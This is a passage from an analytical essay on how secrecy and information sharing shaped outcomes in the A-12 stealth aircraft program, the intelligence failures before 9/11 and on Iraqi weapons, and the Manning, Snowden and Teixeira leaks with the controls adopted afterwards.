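But the task force had put its helicopter unit together from different sources, like much of its organisation. It did this partly for secrecy and partly because, Valliere writes, starting afresh seemed quicker than adapting an existing contingency plan. The chain of command below Vaught was unclear. The senior Marine officer believed he was in charge of the helicopters, but much of Vaught's direction went through a general who was supposedly a consultant on Iran.

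Odom also blamed rivalry between the services and the choices of General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He had a stake in this explanation, since he wanted a new Middle East command and saw the report as a way to win "very large initiatives". He also accepted some blame for encouraging confidence in the mission after seeing too little of the rehearsals.

### What changed afterwards

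The first of the group's two recommendations was a permanent counterterrorist task force, with its own staff and some assigned units, so that a future commander would not have to build an organisation during a crisis. The second was a Special Operations Advisory Panel to provide the review that the Iran planners had lacked.

The panel might have five to seven senior officers, serving or retired, with current clearances and terms of no more than three years. They would meet at least once a year for briefings. In a crisis, several of them would review the plan for the Joint Chiefs but take no part in writing it. Having these cross-cleared reviewers ready in advance would avoid the delay of finding and vetting outsiders in a hurry. Limited terms would keep their experience recent and bring in fresh views.

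The Defense Department created both bodies. A memorandum in the State Department's published records proposed bringing in the new task force's commander and staff from 15 August 1980, before the unclassified report was public, to take over preparations for a possible second rescue in November. Wider changes followed, and the Defense Department's *Failed Iran Hostage Rescue Continues to Teach Lessons 45 Years Later* (2025) lists the need for a US Special Operations Command and better joint training among the mission's lessons.

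The panel would help only if the Joint Chiefs gave it the full plan early enough to make changes and took its objections seriously. Its proposed members were all senior officers, who might share some of the planners' assumptions. The review the group had wanted for Eagle Claw could have included a civilian, such as a retired CIA officer.

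## How secrecy affected the A-12 stealth aircraft program

The US Navy kept some of the Pentagon's usual overseers away from the A-12, a stealth bomber, for more than two years of its development. The program ended without producing an aircraft, and investigators and officials named secrecy as one of the causes. But people with full access had seen the problems early, so it is hard to say how much the access rules contributed to the failure.

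### The aircraft and its contract

In 1984 the Deputy Secretary of Defense told the Navy to replace the A-6 Intruder, a carrier-based bomber. The replacement was to be hard for radar to detect, and the Navy ran the project as a special access program from the start. In January 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the A-12 and build eight aircraft for flight tests. The first was due to fly in June 1990.

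The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) gives a target price of $4.379 billion and a ceiling of $4.777 billion. According to *A-12 Contract and Material* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, the government would pay 60 percent of any costs between those figures and the contractors 40 percent. The contractors would pay all costs above the ceiling. They had agreed to share losses equally, so finishing $1 billion over the ceiling would cost each company about $500 million.

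The work went badly almost from the start. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991), neither company had enough experience with the advanced composite materials the design needed. They had also allowed nine months from design to assembly, when fourteen was normal. Engineering drawings, tools and parts all came late. The aircraft was about 8,000 pounds overweight, and the Navy attributed much of the delay to the contractors' efforts to make it lighter.

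By the end of 1990 the first flight had slipped to September 1992. The Navy expected development to cost $7.5 billion, while the contractors estimated $5.4 billion. Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, refused to bail the companies out, and the Navy cancelled the contract on 7 January 1991. Math and Hathaway (1991), in *Information on the A-12 Default Termination*, told Congress that the program had spent just under $3 billion.

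### How analysts saw the overrun coming

People could see that the A-12 would cost too much without knowing how it evaded radar. The contractors sent the Navy monthly reports of the work they had done, what they had budgeted for it and what it had cost. The budgeted cost divided by the actual cost is called the cost performance index. By late 1990 the A-12's index was 0.71, so each dollar spent had bought 71 cents' worth of planned work. At that rate, work with a target cost of $3.98 billion would cost 3.98 ÷ 0.71, or about $5.6 billion. Even this estimate was optimistic, because the Navy by then expected an index of only 0.44 for the remaining work.

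Several people made forecasts of this kind before the contractors admitted the problem.

| Date | Forecaster | Expected cost above the ceiling | What happened to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | A Navy cost analyst | About $200 million | The program manager gave his superiors a lower figure |
| October 1989 | The Pentagon Comptroller's office | $500 million | Officials withdrew it after the Navy Secretary and the Pentagon's head of acquisition disagreed |
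| March 1990 | Gary Christle, a Pentagon cost analyst | At least $1 billion | It reached Cheney, but without emphasis |
| December 1990 | The Navy's program office | $2.7 billion | Cheney ended the program within weeks |

Christle's forecast is the best evidence that secrecy did harm. He headed an office that normally reviewed cost data on large defence contracts and gave senior managers its own estimates. Abba (2026), one of Christle's analysts, writes in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* that the office could not do this for the A-12 because the program was so highly classified. The Navy sent the contractors' cost reports every quarter to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where Christle worked, but he could not read them because officials there kept them under special access procedures.

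That changed because Cheney had ordered a review of four major aircraft programs in December 1989. Donald Yockey, the deputy head of acquisition, wanted to know the cost status of each program and arranged for Christle's office to see the A-12 data on 26 March 1990. An analyst who was given access that day told Christle that the contract was a disaster. Christle compared the figures with those of earlier aircraft at the same stage and reported the billion-dollar overrun within a day or two.

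### What Cheney heard

Cheney's staff mentioned the new estimate to him twice. On 28 March they said costs could exceed the ceiling by a few hundred million dollars, and on 5 April they put the figure at $1 billion. But John Betti, the head of acquisition, did not present it as a serious warning. He later said he had considered Christle very knowledgeable but "a new kid on the block" on the A-12.

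Betti did ask the contractors about costs. On 13 April the chief executive of General Dynamics told him the work should stay within the ceiling. The executive later told investigators he had thought it might go over by $100 million to $300 million, which the companies could absorb. McDonnell Douglas also expected to stay within the ceiling. On 17 April Betti passed the contractors' views to Cheney, but not his own staff's estimate, and noted that the A-12 was the only one of the four aircraft with a cost or schedule risk.

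On 26 April Cheney told Congress that the A-12 would fly by early 1991 and that its development would stay within the contract ceiling. The contractors may already have known that costs were likely to exceed it. The Navy's program manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, told superiors in May that the companies had acknowledged being "at or over ceiling" on 25 April, the day before Cheney testified. But in a later written statement he gave 4 May as the date they first acknowledged that an overrun was very likely.

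Access rules had little to do with the decision not to tell Gerald Cann, the Navy's senior acquisition official. Elberfeld wanted to give him a frank briefing, but Rear Admiral John Calvert did not want to bring Cann a problem without a solution. Calvert had Elberfeld cut the briefing to a two-page paper, which then shrank to one page. They eventually decided not to tell Cann, and Elberfeld kept quiet at a meeting with him about buying the first six production aircraft. The Navy ordered those aircraft on 31 May for $1.198 billion. The next day the contractors told the Navy that the first flight would be delayed, that they could not absorb the overrun and that the aircraft would not meet some of its specifications.

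### What the access rules changed

If Christle's office had seen the cost reports in July 1989, when the Navy's analyst first noted the likely overrun, it might have warned senior officials eight months earlier. By the end of 1990 the contractors were spending $120 million to $150 million a month. Eight months at that rate comes to about $1 billion to $1.2 billion, probably the most an earlier warning could have saved. The savings could have been smaller because spending may have been lower in 1989, and Cheney took seven months to cancel the program even after the contractors told the Navy the truth.

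The delay also made Christle's analysis easier to dismiss. Navy officials called it compelling, but pointed out that he had only just gained access and did not know the program in detail. Excluding reviewers until late in a project can therefore weaken their influence once they gain access.

Security rules hindered other overseers too. In January 1990 a team of Pentagon cost analysts visited the General Dynamics plant in Fort Worth, Texas, and had to leave their notes with the contractor for a security review. One set disappeared, and the contractor then concluded that it had contained nothing classified. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that the procedure seemed to follow the regulations, but objected to any rule that gave a contractor control over the notes of the people checking its work. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that officials on the program also abandoned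 standard reporting procedures and passed information by word of mouth, which would have made it harder to check later who had known what.

Giving Christle's office access earlier would have exposed few secrets. Its analysts needed monthly cost figures and the records of earlier aircraft, not the shape of the A-12 or how its materials were made. A spy could have learned from the cost data how large the program was and how badly it was going, but not much about how to build a stealth aircraft.

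The Navy's own inquiry nevertheless put most of the blame on poor management rather than secrecy. Chester Paul Beach, a senior Navy lawyer, led the inquiry and reported in November 1990. His team interviewed people under oath, from the contractors' staff to top Pentagon officials, and concluded that the existing controls could have revealed the nature and extent of the problems if officials had operated them properly. Both contractors had good systems for tracking costs, and the analysts had read the trends correctly, but managers had not relied on their reports.

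Betti's role supports Beach's view. He disagreed with the Comptroller's forecast in October 1989, and six months later he heard a second warning from a different office. One person therefore had both warnings, as the argument for unified access requires, and still did not act on them. Abba, who admired Betti, thought the staff had done everything possible to warn him and that any failure was Betti's.

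Beach recommended fixing gaps in oversight that security rules had caused, and creating a pool of experts from across the Defense Department to carry out special reviews. But Abba recalls that a Pentagon office like his usually discovered problems too late, so his office spent the following years helping program managers use the data themselves.

### Fixed prices and reasons to hide bad news

The contract gave almost everyone involved a reason to be optimistic about costs. The contractors would have to pay for an overrun themselves, and admitting one would immediately reduce their income. The government reimbursed 80 percent of their costs each month, but it was supposed to cut these payments once the expected total exceeded the ceiling. When officials finally accepted an estimate of about $5.35 billion, they reduced payments to 90.4 percent of the usual amount. Auditors calculated that the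 government had already overpaid the contractors by $227 million.

The Navy's managers wanted the program to survive. *An Analysis of Cost Overruns on Defense Acquisition Contracts* notes that a program office is necessarily an advocate for its program, so its estimates may be unrealistically optimistic. According to GAO's *Naval Aviation* (1992), the Navy accepted a major design review in December 1989 even though the contractors had not finished the work. Beach found that the companies, with the Navy's approval, had made the program falsely appear to be progressing by postponing critical work to later stages.

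Beach supported Captain Elberfeld's claim to have told superiors "repeatedly and forcefully" about major challenges, but criticised him for underestimating the signs of higher costs. Elberfeld may have believed his own figures, since he expected the contractors to become more efficient. The Navy Secretary censured and reassigned Elberfeld and another officer and forced a third into retirement, and Betti resigned.

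Unclassified programs failed in similar ways. Many years earlier, whistleblower Ernest Fitzgerald had used the same type of data as Christle to expose overruns on the C-5 transport aircraft. The Pentagon had created Christle's analytical role in the 1970s because so many programs kept producing late surprises. GAO's *Defense Contracting* (1992) reported that officials administering various contracts had not routinely used the most timely signs of overruns, so the payment errors on the A-12 were not unique to secret work.

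The C-17 transport, one of the other three aircraft in Cheney's review, is a closer comparison. It was not secret, and McDonnell Douglas was developing it under a fixed-price contract. It also went over its contract ceiling, despite Betti's assurance to Cheney, and in 1993 the Defense Department disciplined several Air Force officials over their handling of the program. The C-17 eventually entered service, and the two aircraft posed very different technical problems, but the C-17 shows that a fixed price and protective managers could hide an overrun even without special access rules.

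Secrecy probably delayed the discovery of the A-12's cost overrun by some months and gave officials another excuse to ignore it. Opening the cost reports to more people probably would not have saved the program, because the aircraft would still have been too heavy and too hard to build.

### Stealth knowledge from other programs

The contractors also made a more serious accusation, that the government already knew from other secret programs how to design and manufacture stealth aircraft and had not told them. If they were right, compartments helped cause the A-12's technical problems.

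The Air Force had two stealth aircraft, Lockheed's F-117A and Northrop's B-2 bomber. Northrop had also led a team that lost the A-12 development contract to General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas. The Navy had chosen two companies that lacked some of Northrop's experience, and sharing what the government knew might have given them Northrop's methods.

Commercial rivalry also discouraged sharing. General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas were partners on the A-12 but competitors for the Air Force's next fighter. On that fighter, General Dynamics was working with Lockheed and Boeing, and McDonnell Douglas with Northrop. A Pentagon analyst told Air & Space Forces Magazine that each A-12 partner had technologies that could have helped the aircraft but was unwilling to share them. Giving everyone access to the same program would not have removed the companies' commercial reason to withhold technology.

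The contractors' accusation also served their interests. They made it in a claim for about $1.4 billion at the end of 1990, when the Navy was threatening to cancel the contract. In the same claim, they blamed the Navy's acquisition strategy and argued that the work was commercially impossible. But the timing proves little, because people cannot easily complain about information they don't know exists. The accusation also fits the problems they had. Hodges, the judge who first heard the case, noted in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. United States* (1996) that the contractors had particular difficulty keeping the aircraft's weight within the permitted range. Weight and materials were among the subjects on which the Air Force later said it had secrets to protect.

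### Why the courts could not settle it

After cancelling the contract for default, the Navy demanded the return of $1.35 billion it had paid for work it had never accepted. The contractors sued. They relied on a rule about "superior knowledge", meaning information the government has that is vital to the job and hard for the contractor to discover. The government must not silently withhold such knowledge or mislead the contractor about it. If the government had broken this rule, the contractors' failure to deliver might be excusable.

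To decide the point, a court would have to find out what the government knew about stealth, what it had told the contractors and whether the information it withheld would have made a difference. The attempt failed, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), reproduced on the legal site FindLaw. The government let ten members of the contractors' litigation team see secret information about the B-2 and F-117A, and let four of them see even the most sensitive parts, but it refused to disclose certain other aspects of stealth technology.

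In March 1993 a former Navy official, answering questions from both sides, revealed military secrets that neither legal team was authorised to know. Copies of the unclassified testimony circulated for a month before security officials noticed. More secrets came out in another witness session in July. The acting Air Force Secretary, Merrill McPeak, then warned that even simple questions could expose secrets about the weight, materials and radar signature of stealth aircraft, or reveal the existence of covert programs.

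The trial court stopped the inquiry. It thought both sides could make a persuasive case with the evidence they had, but that any ruling would be "a sham" if several layers of possibly decisive facts stayed hidden. It still let the government pursue its own claim. Justice Elena Kagan summed up the result as heads or tails, the government wins, according to *High Court Hears Oral Argument in State Secrets Privilege Case* (Donohue, 2011).

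The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that arrangement in May 2011. It held that neither side can get relief when a contractor has a plausible defence that a court cannot examine without exposing state secrets. The government could not use the courts to recover its $1.35 billion, and the contractors could not collect the $1.2 billion the trial court had once awarded them. Justice Antonin Scalia observed that even refusing to answer could give away secrets. The government had kept withholding information after opening the B-2 and F-117A files, which suggested it had other stealth programs to hide.

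The justices left open whether the government had any duty to share highly classified knowledge. The Federal Circuit took up that question in July 2011 in *The Boeing Co. v. United States*, along with the government's argument that it owed the contractors only the information listed in the contract. The parties settled in 2014 after more than two decades of litigation, and the public still does not know whether the missing knowledge would have made the A-12 lighter or cheaper.

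### The F-117

Lockheed's F-117 shows that a very secret aircraft program could succeed. It first flew in 1981, less than three years after full-scale development began, and the government did not acknowledge it until 1988. Lockheed's Skunk Works, a small advanced-projects unit, designed and built it. The unit kept outsiders away and had a few engineers work closely with the people making the aircraft, similar to the open discussion allowed inside Los Alamos.

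In a RAND study, *Application of F-117 Acquisition Strategy to Other Programs*, Smith, Shulman and Leonard (1996) recommended that more programs delegate a great deal of authority to the program office and write only a few performance requirements into the contract, as the government had done for the F-117. They warned that this required considerable trust between the agencies involved and between the government and the contractor. Many of the controls that officials had waived for the F-117 existed because such trust was usually absent.

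Elberfeld, who ran the A-12 program, also had a small staff and full authority, but he used that position to present an optimistic picture, and his superiors helped keep bad news from Cann. Reducing outside checks is much riskier when the people inside have a financial or career reason to hide trouble. The F-117 example is also subject to selection bias, since a secret aircraft that failed quietly might never have attracted a public study.

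Two other differences probably mattered more than the number of people with access. Lockheed flew small test aircraft before starting full-scale development, whereas the A-12's contractors did not have to build a prototype first. Lockheed's team also already had most of the stealth expertise it needed inside its own compartment. The A-12 team had to develop that expertise under a fixed-price contract, and may have been unable to learn from the programs that already had it.

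## US intelligence agencies and the move to wide sharing and back

The A-12's contractors complained that the government did not share knowledge between secret programs. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, similar complaints about US intelligence agencies led the government to give far more people access to a wider range of secrets. In 2010 a soldier used that access to copy about 250,000 diplomatic cables, and agencies began to restrict it again. The same institutions thus loosened and then tightened their rules, but so much else changed in those years that any comparison between the periods is rough.

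### Two hijackers and a visa

Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi were among the five men who hijacked the plane that hit the Pentagon. In January 2000 the CIA tracked Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected al Qaeda members in Kuala Lumpur. It knew he had a US visa, and in March it learned Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry that reported in 2004, found that the CIA did not tell the FBI about the visa or put Mihdhar on the State Department's watchlist.

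The agencies had several more chances in 2001. The FBI was investigating the bombing of the USS Cole, an American destroyer, and knew that a man called Khallad had helped direct it. In January a source who worked with both agencies identified Khallad in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur, which linked Mihdhar to the bombing. The CIA officer who interviewed the source usually didn't translate for the FBI agent present, and the identification appeared only in the CIA's internal operational reports, which the agent could not read. The CIA officer may not have understood why the identification mattered.

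On 11 June, analysts from both agencies showed photographs from Kuala Lumpur to the FBI's Cole investigators in New York. The investigators asked why someone had been following the people in them. An FBI analyst, whom the Commission calls "Jane", had reports on the Kuala Lumpur meeting from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. But the reports carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without the Justice Department's permission, so she kept quiet. A CIA analyst, "Dave", knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he later said he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Jane assumed he would have spoken up if he had known the answers. Mihdhar received a new visa two days later and flew to New York on 4 July.

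"John", a CIA official working at the FBI, asked "Mary", an FBI analyst working at the CIA, to reread the Kuala Lumpur material in her free time. She started on 24 July and by 21 August had found the visa and Hazmi's flight. The next day, immigration officials told her and Jane that Mihdhar had entered the country in July. Mary had much the same access as a cross-cleared reviewer, but she needed four weeks to find facts that the CIA had held for more than a year.

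Jane asked the New York office to search for the two men but marked the request "routine", which gave it 30 days to respond. A Cole investigator wanted to help, but she told him that the "wall", a set of rules separating intelligence work from criminal cases, barred him from the search. He replied angrily that "someday someone will die". Jane had misunderstood the rules. The investigator could have searched for Mihdhar under the existing Cole case, and the NSA had approved passing on its information. The job went instead to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. The Commission thought a bigger effort might have found the men, who were using their real names, but only with luck.

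### Phoenix, Minneapolis and a nickname

In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned headquarters in a memo that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. He suggested compiling a list of the schools and discussing his theory with other agencies. The managers the memo was addressed to did not see it until after the September 11 attacks, and the New York office received it but did nothing. The 9/11 Commission did not think that acting on the memo would have uncovered the plot, but said it might have made the FBI take its next lead more seriously.

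That lead came in August from Minnesota, where Zacarias Moussaoui wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747 although he knew little about flying. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. To search his laptop under an intelligence warrant, the FBI had to show that he was probably an agent of a foreign power, and officials at its headquarters thought the evidence was too weak. Ahmed Ressam, a captured terrorist already cooperating with investigators, could have identified Moussaoui from the Afghan training camps, but the FBI learned this only after the attacks. British intelligence that placed Moussaoui in an al Qaeda camp arrived on 13 September.

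By late August the hunt for the two men, the Phoenix memo and the Moussaoui case had all reached the same section of FBI headquarters. CIA director George Tenet had received a briefing on Moussaoui titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He regarded the matter as an FBI case and did not raise it with the White House.

Another missed connection was entirely within the CIA. That spring its analysts had studied reports about someone called Mukhtar who seemed to be planning attacks. In June a source reported that a man was sending recruits to join colleagues in the United States. The CIA took the man to be Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who was later identified as the main planner of 9/11. On 28 August the CIA's Bin Ladin unit learned from a cable that Mohammed's nickname was Mukhtar. But a branch that specialised in catching fugitives had taken over responsibility for Mohammed, so no unit had the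 job of interpreting new reports about him.

| Missed connection in 2001 | Main obstacle | Would wider access have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Khallad's link to Mihdhar | The FBI could not read the CIA's operational reports | Probably |
| The New York meeting | A legal restriction on NSA reports, and a CIA analyst's silence | Probably, if the investigators had searched for Mihdhar's name |
| The Phoenix memo | Managers did not read it | Very little |
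| The Cole investigator's offer | An FBI analyst misread the legal rules | No |
| Moussaoui's laptop | A legal standard of proof, and evidence nobody obtained in time | Only slightly |
| Mukhtar's identity | Nobody had the job of comparing the reports | No |

Compartments and legal restrictions did real damage in the first two cases, which were the closest to two of the hijackers. In most of the others, people already had the information or permission they needed, so wider access would have been only a partial remedy even if it had worked perfectly.

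### The argument for a duty to share

The 9/11 Commission nevertheless called resistance to sharing information the biggest obstacle to analysis that drew on all sources. It objected mainly that need-to-know rules assume "it is possible to know, in advance, who will need to use the information". Jane and Dave could not have known which detail would matter to the Cole investigators, who could not ask for a visa record they had never heard of.

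Officials also had an incentive to withhold information, because they could be prosecuted or disciplined for sharing too much but faced no penalty for sharing too little. The Commission wanted agencies to stop treating information as their own and accept a duty to share it.

Under the proposal, agencies would keep their own databases but let others search them. Each report would start with the information in its most shareable form, separated from the sources and methods behind it. Readers could request more detail, the network's rules would determine whether they got it, and a log would record who had seen what. The network would control access to each piece of data, so joining it would not give someone access to everything on it.

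### Curveball

While the Commission was working, another intelligence failure came to light. In a joint estimate in October 2002, the agencies had concluded that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them. After the invasion, American investigators found neither. The *Case Study* in the 2005 report of the WMD Commission, a panel appointed by President Bush, traced the claim about mobile plants mainly to one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

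The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency got Curveball's information second-hand from Germany's intelligence service, which controlled him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. The Pentagon agency distributed almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The Germans refused direct access to him, saying he would not speak to Americans. They also would not vouch for his information or let the CIA see the original transcripts of his interviews, according to the National Security Archive.

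Protecting the source therefore hid the information analysts most needed to judge him, including how he behaved and exactly what he had said. They could check whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, but a chemical engineer could invent one that passed both tests. The Pentagon officials who distributed his reports saw themselves as only a "conduit" and did not investigate him. The Senate Intelligence Committee criticised this as a serious lapse in 2004, and the WMD Commission agreed.

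The problem went beyond one informant. In a conclusion about terrorism reporting, reproduced by OnTheIssues, the Senate committee found that rules for protecting sources encouraged officers to leave out relevant details about those sources. The WMD Commission found that analysts reading a series of CIA reports often couldn't tell whether they came from several people or just one. The estimate cited multiple sources for the mobile plants, but Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and two others had supplied one each. It also used a report from a fourth man, whom the Pentagon had declared a fabricator months earlier, because nobody had withdrawn the report.

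Some people did have reasons to doubt Curveball:

- **May 2000.** A Defense Department official working with the CIA met him and noticed that he spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. He also seemed to have a hangover.
- **Early 2001.** The Germans reported that he was "out of control" and that they could not find him.
- **2001.** Satellite images showed a wall across the path he said the mobile plants used.
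- **April 2002.** Another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it still believed much of his account.

The CIA's operations staff shared their warnings about the source with the agency's own biological weapons analysts but not with analysts elsewhere. The CIA analysts kept believing him and suggested that the wall might be a temporary structure meant to fool American satellites. The analysts who knew most about the source's problems were therefore among his strongest defenders, and it is hard to be confident that others would have reacted differently to the same facts. The WMD Commission contrasted this with 9/11 and concluded that the problem in the Iraq case was that "most analysts were thinking the same thing".

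Information also failed to travel in the other direction. In the autumn of 2002 a German representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator. The chief passed this on but thought it "no big deal" because he assumed the estimate had plenty of other evidence. In December one of his subordinates argued fiercely with a CIA analyst who trusted Curveball, and the analyst won. Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the claim at the United Nations in February 2003. He had tried to remove doubtful material from his speech, but nobody told him that Curveball's reliability was in question.

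A short exchange could have corrected much of this without revealing the source's name or location. The operations officers needed to know that the case for mobile plants rested on one man, and the estimate's readers needed to know that his handlers distrusted him.

Sharing reports without their sources also caused errors. Western intelligence services exchanged reports so freely that several could rely on the same source and appear to confirm one another. This is a problem for the 9/11 Commission's proposal to separate information from its sources. Separating them would let more people read a report, but those readers would lack the source details they need to recognise a fabricator, and would think to ask for them only if something made them suspicious.

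Some of the remedies were therefore modest. In September 2004 the CIA began to describe its sources more fully, and agencies that supplied reports for a joint estimate had to verify the sources' reliability. These changes gave readers better information but did not necessarily let more people see the reports.

### Putting secrets on shared networks

Other reforms did give more people access to intelligence. Congress removed much of the wall between criminal and intelligence investigations in October 2001. In 2004 it created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the agencies and wrote into law the new National Counterterrorism Center, where analysts could search many agencies' databases. Analysts also got Intellipedia, an internal encyclopedia that they could write and edit together across agencies.

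A 2009 directive from the Director of National Intelligence came closest to the Commission's design. It separated discovering that information existed from reading it. Authorised analysts, who previously had to know what to ask for, could now find out that another agency held something relevant and request it. An agency that refused had to justify its decision.

The State Department's arrangement was simpler and riskier. Embassies report to Washington in messages called cables, and the department put many of these in a database on SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for information classified up to Secret. Hundreds of thousands of people could use the network, though the department generally left out the most sensitive cables. The Pentagon wanted as much intelligence as possible to reach troops in Iraq and Afghanistan quickly, so a junior analyst at a remote base could read cables from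 embassies around the world.

### What Chelsea Manning copied

Chelsea Manning was a 22-year-old Army intelligence analyst who assessed threats from Shia militias at a base east of Baghdad. An officer had pointed the analysts to the State Department's cables as background on Iraqi politics, so Manning had a legitimate reason to read some of them. In the spring of 2010, Manning used an automated download program to copy 251,287 cables in about two weeks, and sent them to WikiLeaks. Manning also gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military reports from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. A court-martial sentenced Manning to 35 years in prison in 2013, and President Obama commuted most of the sentence in 2017.

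Reading the cables at one minute each would take more than 500 eight-hour working days. No analyst's job could have required that many in two weeks. A simple limit on volume would have exposed the copying without stopping anyone from looking up a cable about Baghdad, but the network had no effective alarm for copying on that scale. The computers in Manning's workplace could write to discs, and soldiers routinely brought in discs of music.

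Supervision also failed. Manning's supervisors had seen repeated outbursts, and one had written memos about Manning's mental state. The Army still sent Manning to Iraq and let Manning use classified material until May 2010, when Manning struck another soldier. Emotional trouble doesn't mean someone will leak secrets, but the Army had several chances to reconsider Manning's wide access and didn't take them.

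The leak depended on sharing, because without it an Army analyst in Iraq could not have reached State Department files from around the world. But its scale depended on bulk copying that nobody monitored. More than half of the cables were unclassified and only about 6 percent were Secret, so a limit on copying would have protected many cables that strict compartments would never have covered.

### Withdrawal and Executive Order 13587

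In late November 2010, as newspapers published the first cables, the State Department disconnected its database from SIPRNet. It still sent cables directly to the agencies it thought needed them. That kept routine reporting going, but the sender again had to guess who would find a cable useful.

The Defense Department took narrower measures, which limited copying but hardly interfered with reading. It told a Senate committee in March 2011 that it had stopped most SIPRNet computers from writing to removable media such as discs and memory sticks, leaving about one in eight able to do so for operational reasons.

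In October 2011, President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which covered both sharing and safeguarding classified information on computer networks. Every agency that used such networks had to appoint a senior official to oversee both tasks and set up a program to detect insider threats, meaning employees or contractors who might misuse their access. A steering committee would set government-wide priorities, and a new National Insider Threat Task Force would help agencies develop their programs. Standards issued in November 2012 required agencies to monitor what people did on classified networks.

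The order allowed wide access to continue, on the condition that agencies monitored how people used it, rather than bringing back the rules of 2001. The success of this compromise depended on how quickly agencies installed the monitoring and whether anyone acted on the results.

### Snowden and Teixeira

The House Intelligence Committee later concluded that Edward Snowden, a contractor who helped run the NSA's computer systems in Hawaii, began copying files in bulk in the summer of 2012, about nine months after Obama's order. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing the files, which revealed, among other things, that the NSA was collecting Americans' telephone records. The committee said he removed 1.5 million documents, but how many he took and how many he gave to journalists are disputed.

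Snowden's job included moving files around the NSA's internal network, so copying them did not look unusual. The agency had also not installed its newest monitoring software at his site, reportedly because the network there lacked the capacity. Sharing among American agencies contributed less to this leak than to Manning's, since most of the files belonged to the NSA or its foreign partners. The leak was possible because an administrator could both see many files and move them in bulk.

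The NSA responded by requiring two people for some sensitive operations and planning to employ far fewer system administrators. But in 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with special access to its systems, or fully introduced the technology to oversee them.

Jack Teixeira's leak was smaller but in some ways more discouraging, because it came after a decade of reforms. He was a young member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard who maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit. From 2022 he shared Top Secret information, much of it about the war in Ukraine, with an online chat group. He typed it out at first and later photographed printed pages at home. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and received a 15-year sentence.

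The Air Force inspector general reported in December 2023 that Teixeira's supervisors had known for months that he was looking at intelligence unrelated to his job. Colleagues saw him taking notes on it, and superiors told him to stop. Some people who knew did not tell security officials everything they knew. The inspector general thought that full reporting could have ended the leak several months earlier. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

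The unit had also invited its technical staff to intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. Oppenheimer had defended the colloquium at Los Alamos with a similar argument. The inspector general objected that the briefings gave the technicians more information than they needed and made it less clear what they were allowed to look at.

| | Manning | Snowden | Teixeira |
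|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Intelligence analyst | Systems administrator | Network technician |
| Content the job required | A small part | Very little | Very little |
| Method | Automated download, then discs | Automated copying | Notes, then photographs of printed pages |
| Amount | Hundreds of thousands of documents | Up to 1.5 million documents, disputed | Hundreds of pages |
| Missed safeguard | No effective alarm for bulk copying | Newest monitoring software not installed | Warnings not fully reported |

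### Did sharing prevent errors?

There is no good count of the attacks or mistakes that wider sharing prevented. Agencies rarely publish their successes, and it is hard to show that a plot would have gone undetected under the old rules.

A 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway is one of the better examples. The NSA intercepted an email asking an al Qaeda contact in Pakistan about explosives and passed it to the FBI, which identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, a Colorado resident, and stopped the plot. The agencies moved much faster than they had with Mihdhar, but one agency was sending a specific lead to another, which didn't require either to open its files to hundreds of thousands of people.

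Three months later, on Christmas Day, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner approaching Detroit, but the bomb did not explode properly and passengers overpowered him. His father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria about him in November, and the NSA had picked up reports that al Qaeda's branch in Yemen was preparing a Nigerian for an attack. Analysts at the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center had access to both pieces of information, but nobody connected them. A misspelled name had also kept the State Department from noticing that he held a US visa. The White House review concluded that, unlike before 9/11, the agencies had shared the information but failed to understand it.

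This is fairly strong evidence that access alone is not enough. It does not show that sharing was useless, since analysts without access to both reports would have had no chance of connecting them. But each additional database gives an analyst more to search, and the center had not made anyone clearly responsible for following up such fragments.

### What the controls kept

Limits on copying are the easiest of the new controls to defend because analysts can still compare reports on a screen when they cannot copy 250,000 of them to a disc. The limits probably reduced the size of later leaks, since Teixeira had to copy a few pages at a time, though they could not prevent him from writing out documents by hand or photographing them. Administrators like Snowden are harder to restrict because they need to move files in bulk. Requiring a second person to approve large transfers slows administrators'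 work but does not reduce the information available to analysts.

Logging has a more mixed record. Records of Teixeira's computer use helped the FBI build its case, and they included a search for the word "leak" a week before his arrest. But he had been sharing secrets for more than a year by then. Investigators seem to have moved faster in the later case of Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst who printed and leaked two Top Secret documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran in October 2024. The documents appeared online the next day, and the FBI arrested him less than four weeks later. In June 2025 a court sentenced him to just over three years. The quick arrest may deter others, but it came after the plans were public.

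Limiting access by role could do the most to reduce leaks, but it could also do the most to bring back the failures of 2001. It suits technicians, who can keep a network running without reading what is on it, and stricter rules would have stopped Teixeira with little disruption to his work. Analysts, however, sometimes find important information outside their assignments. Mary found the hijackers' visa and flight while reading old cables in her spare time, outside her normal duties, and a system that flagged people for looking at material unrelated to their assignments might have flagged her. A supervisor could have distinguished her from Teixeira by asking each of them what they were looking for.

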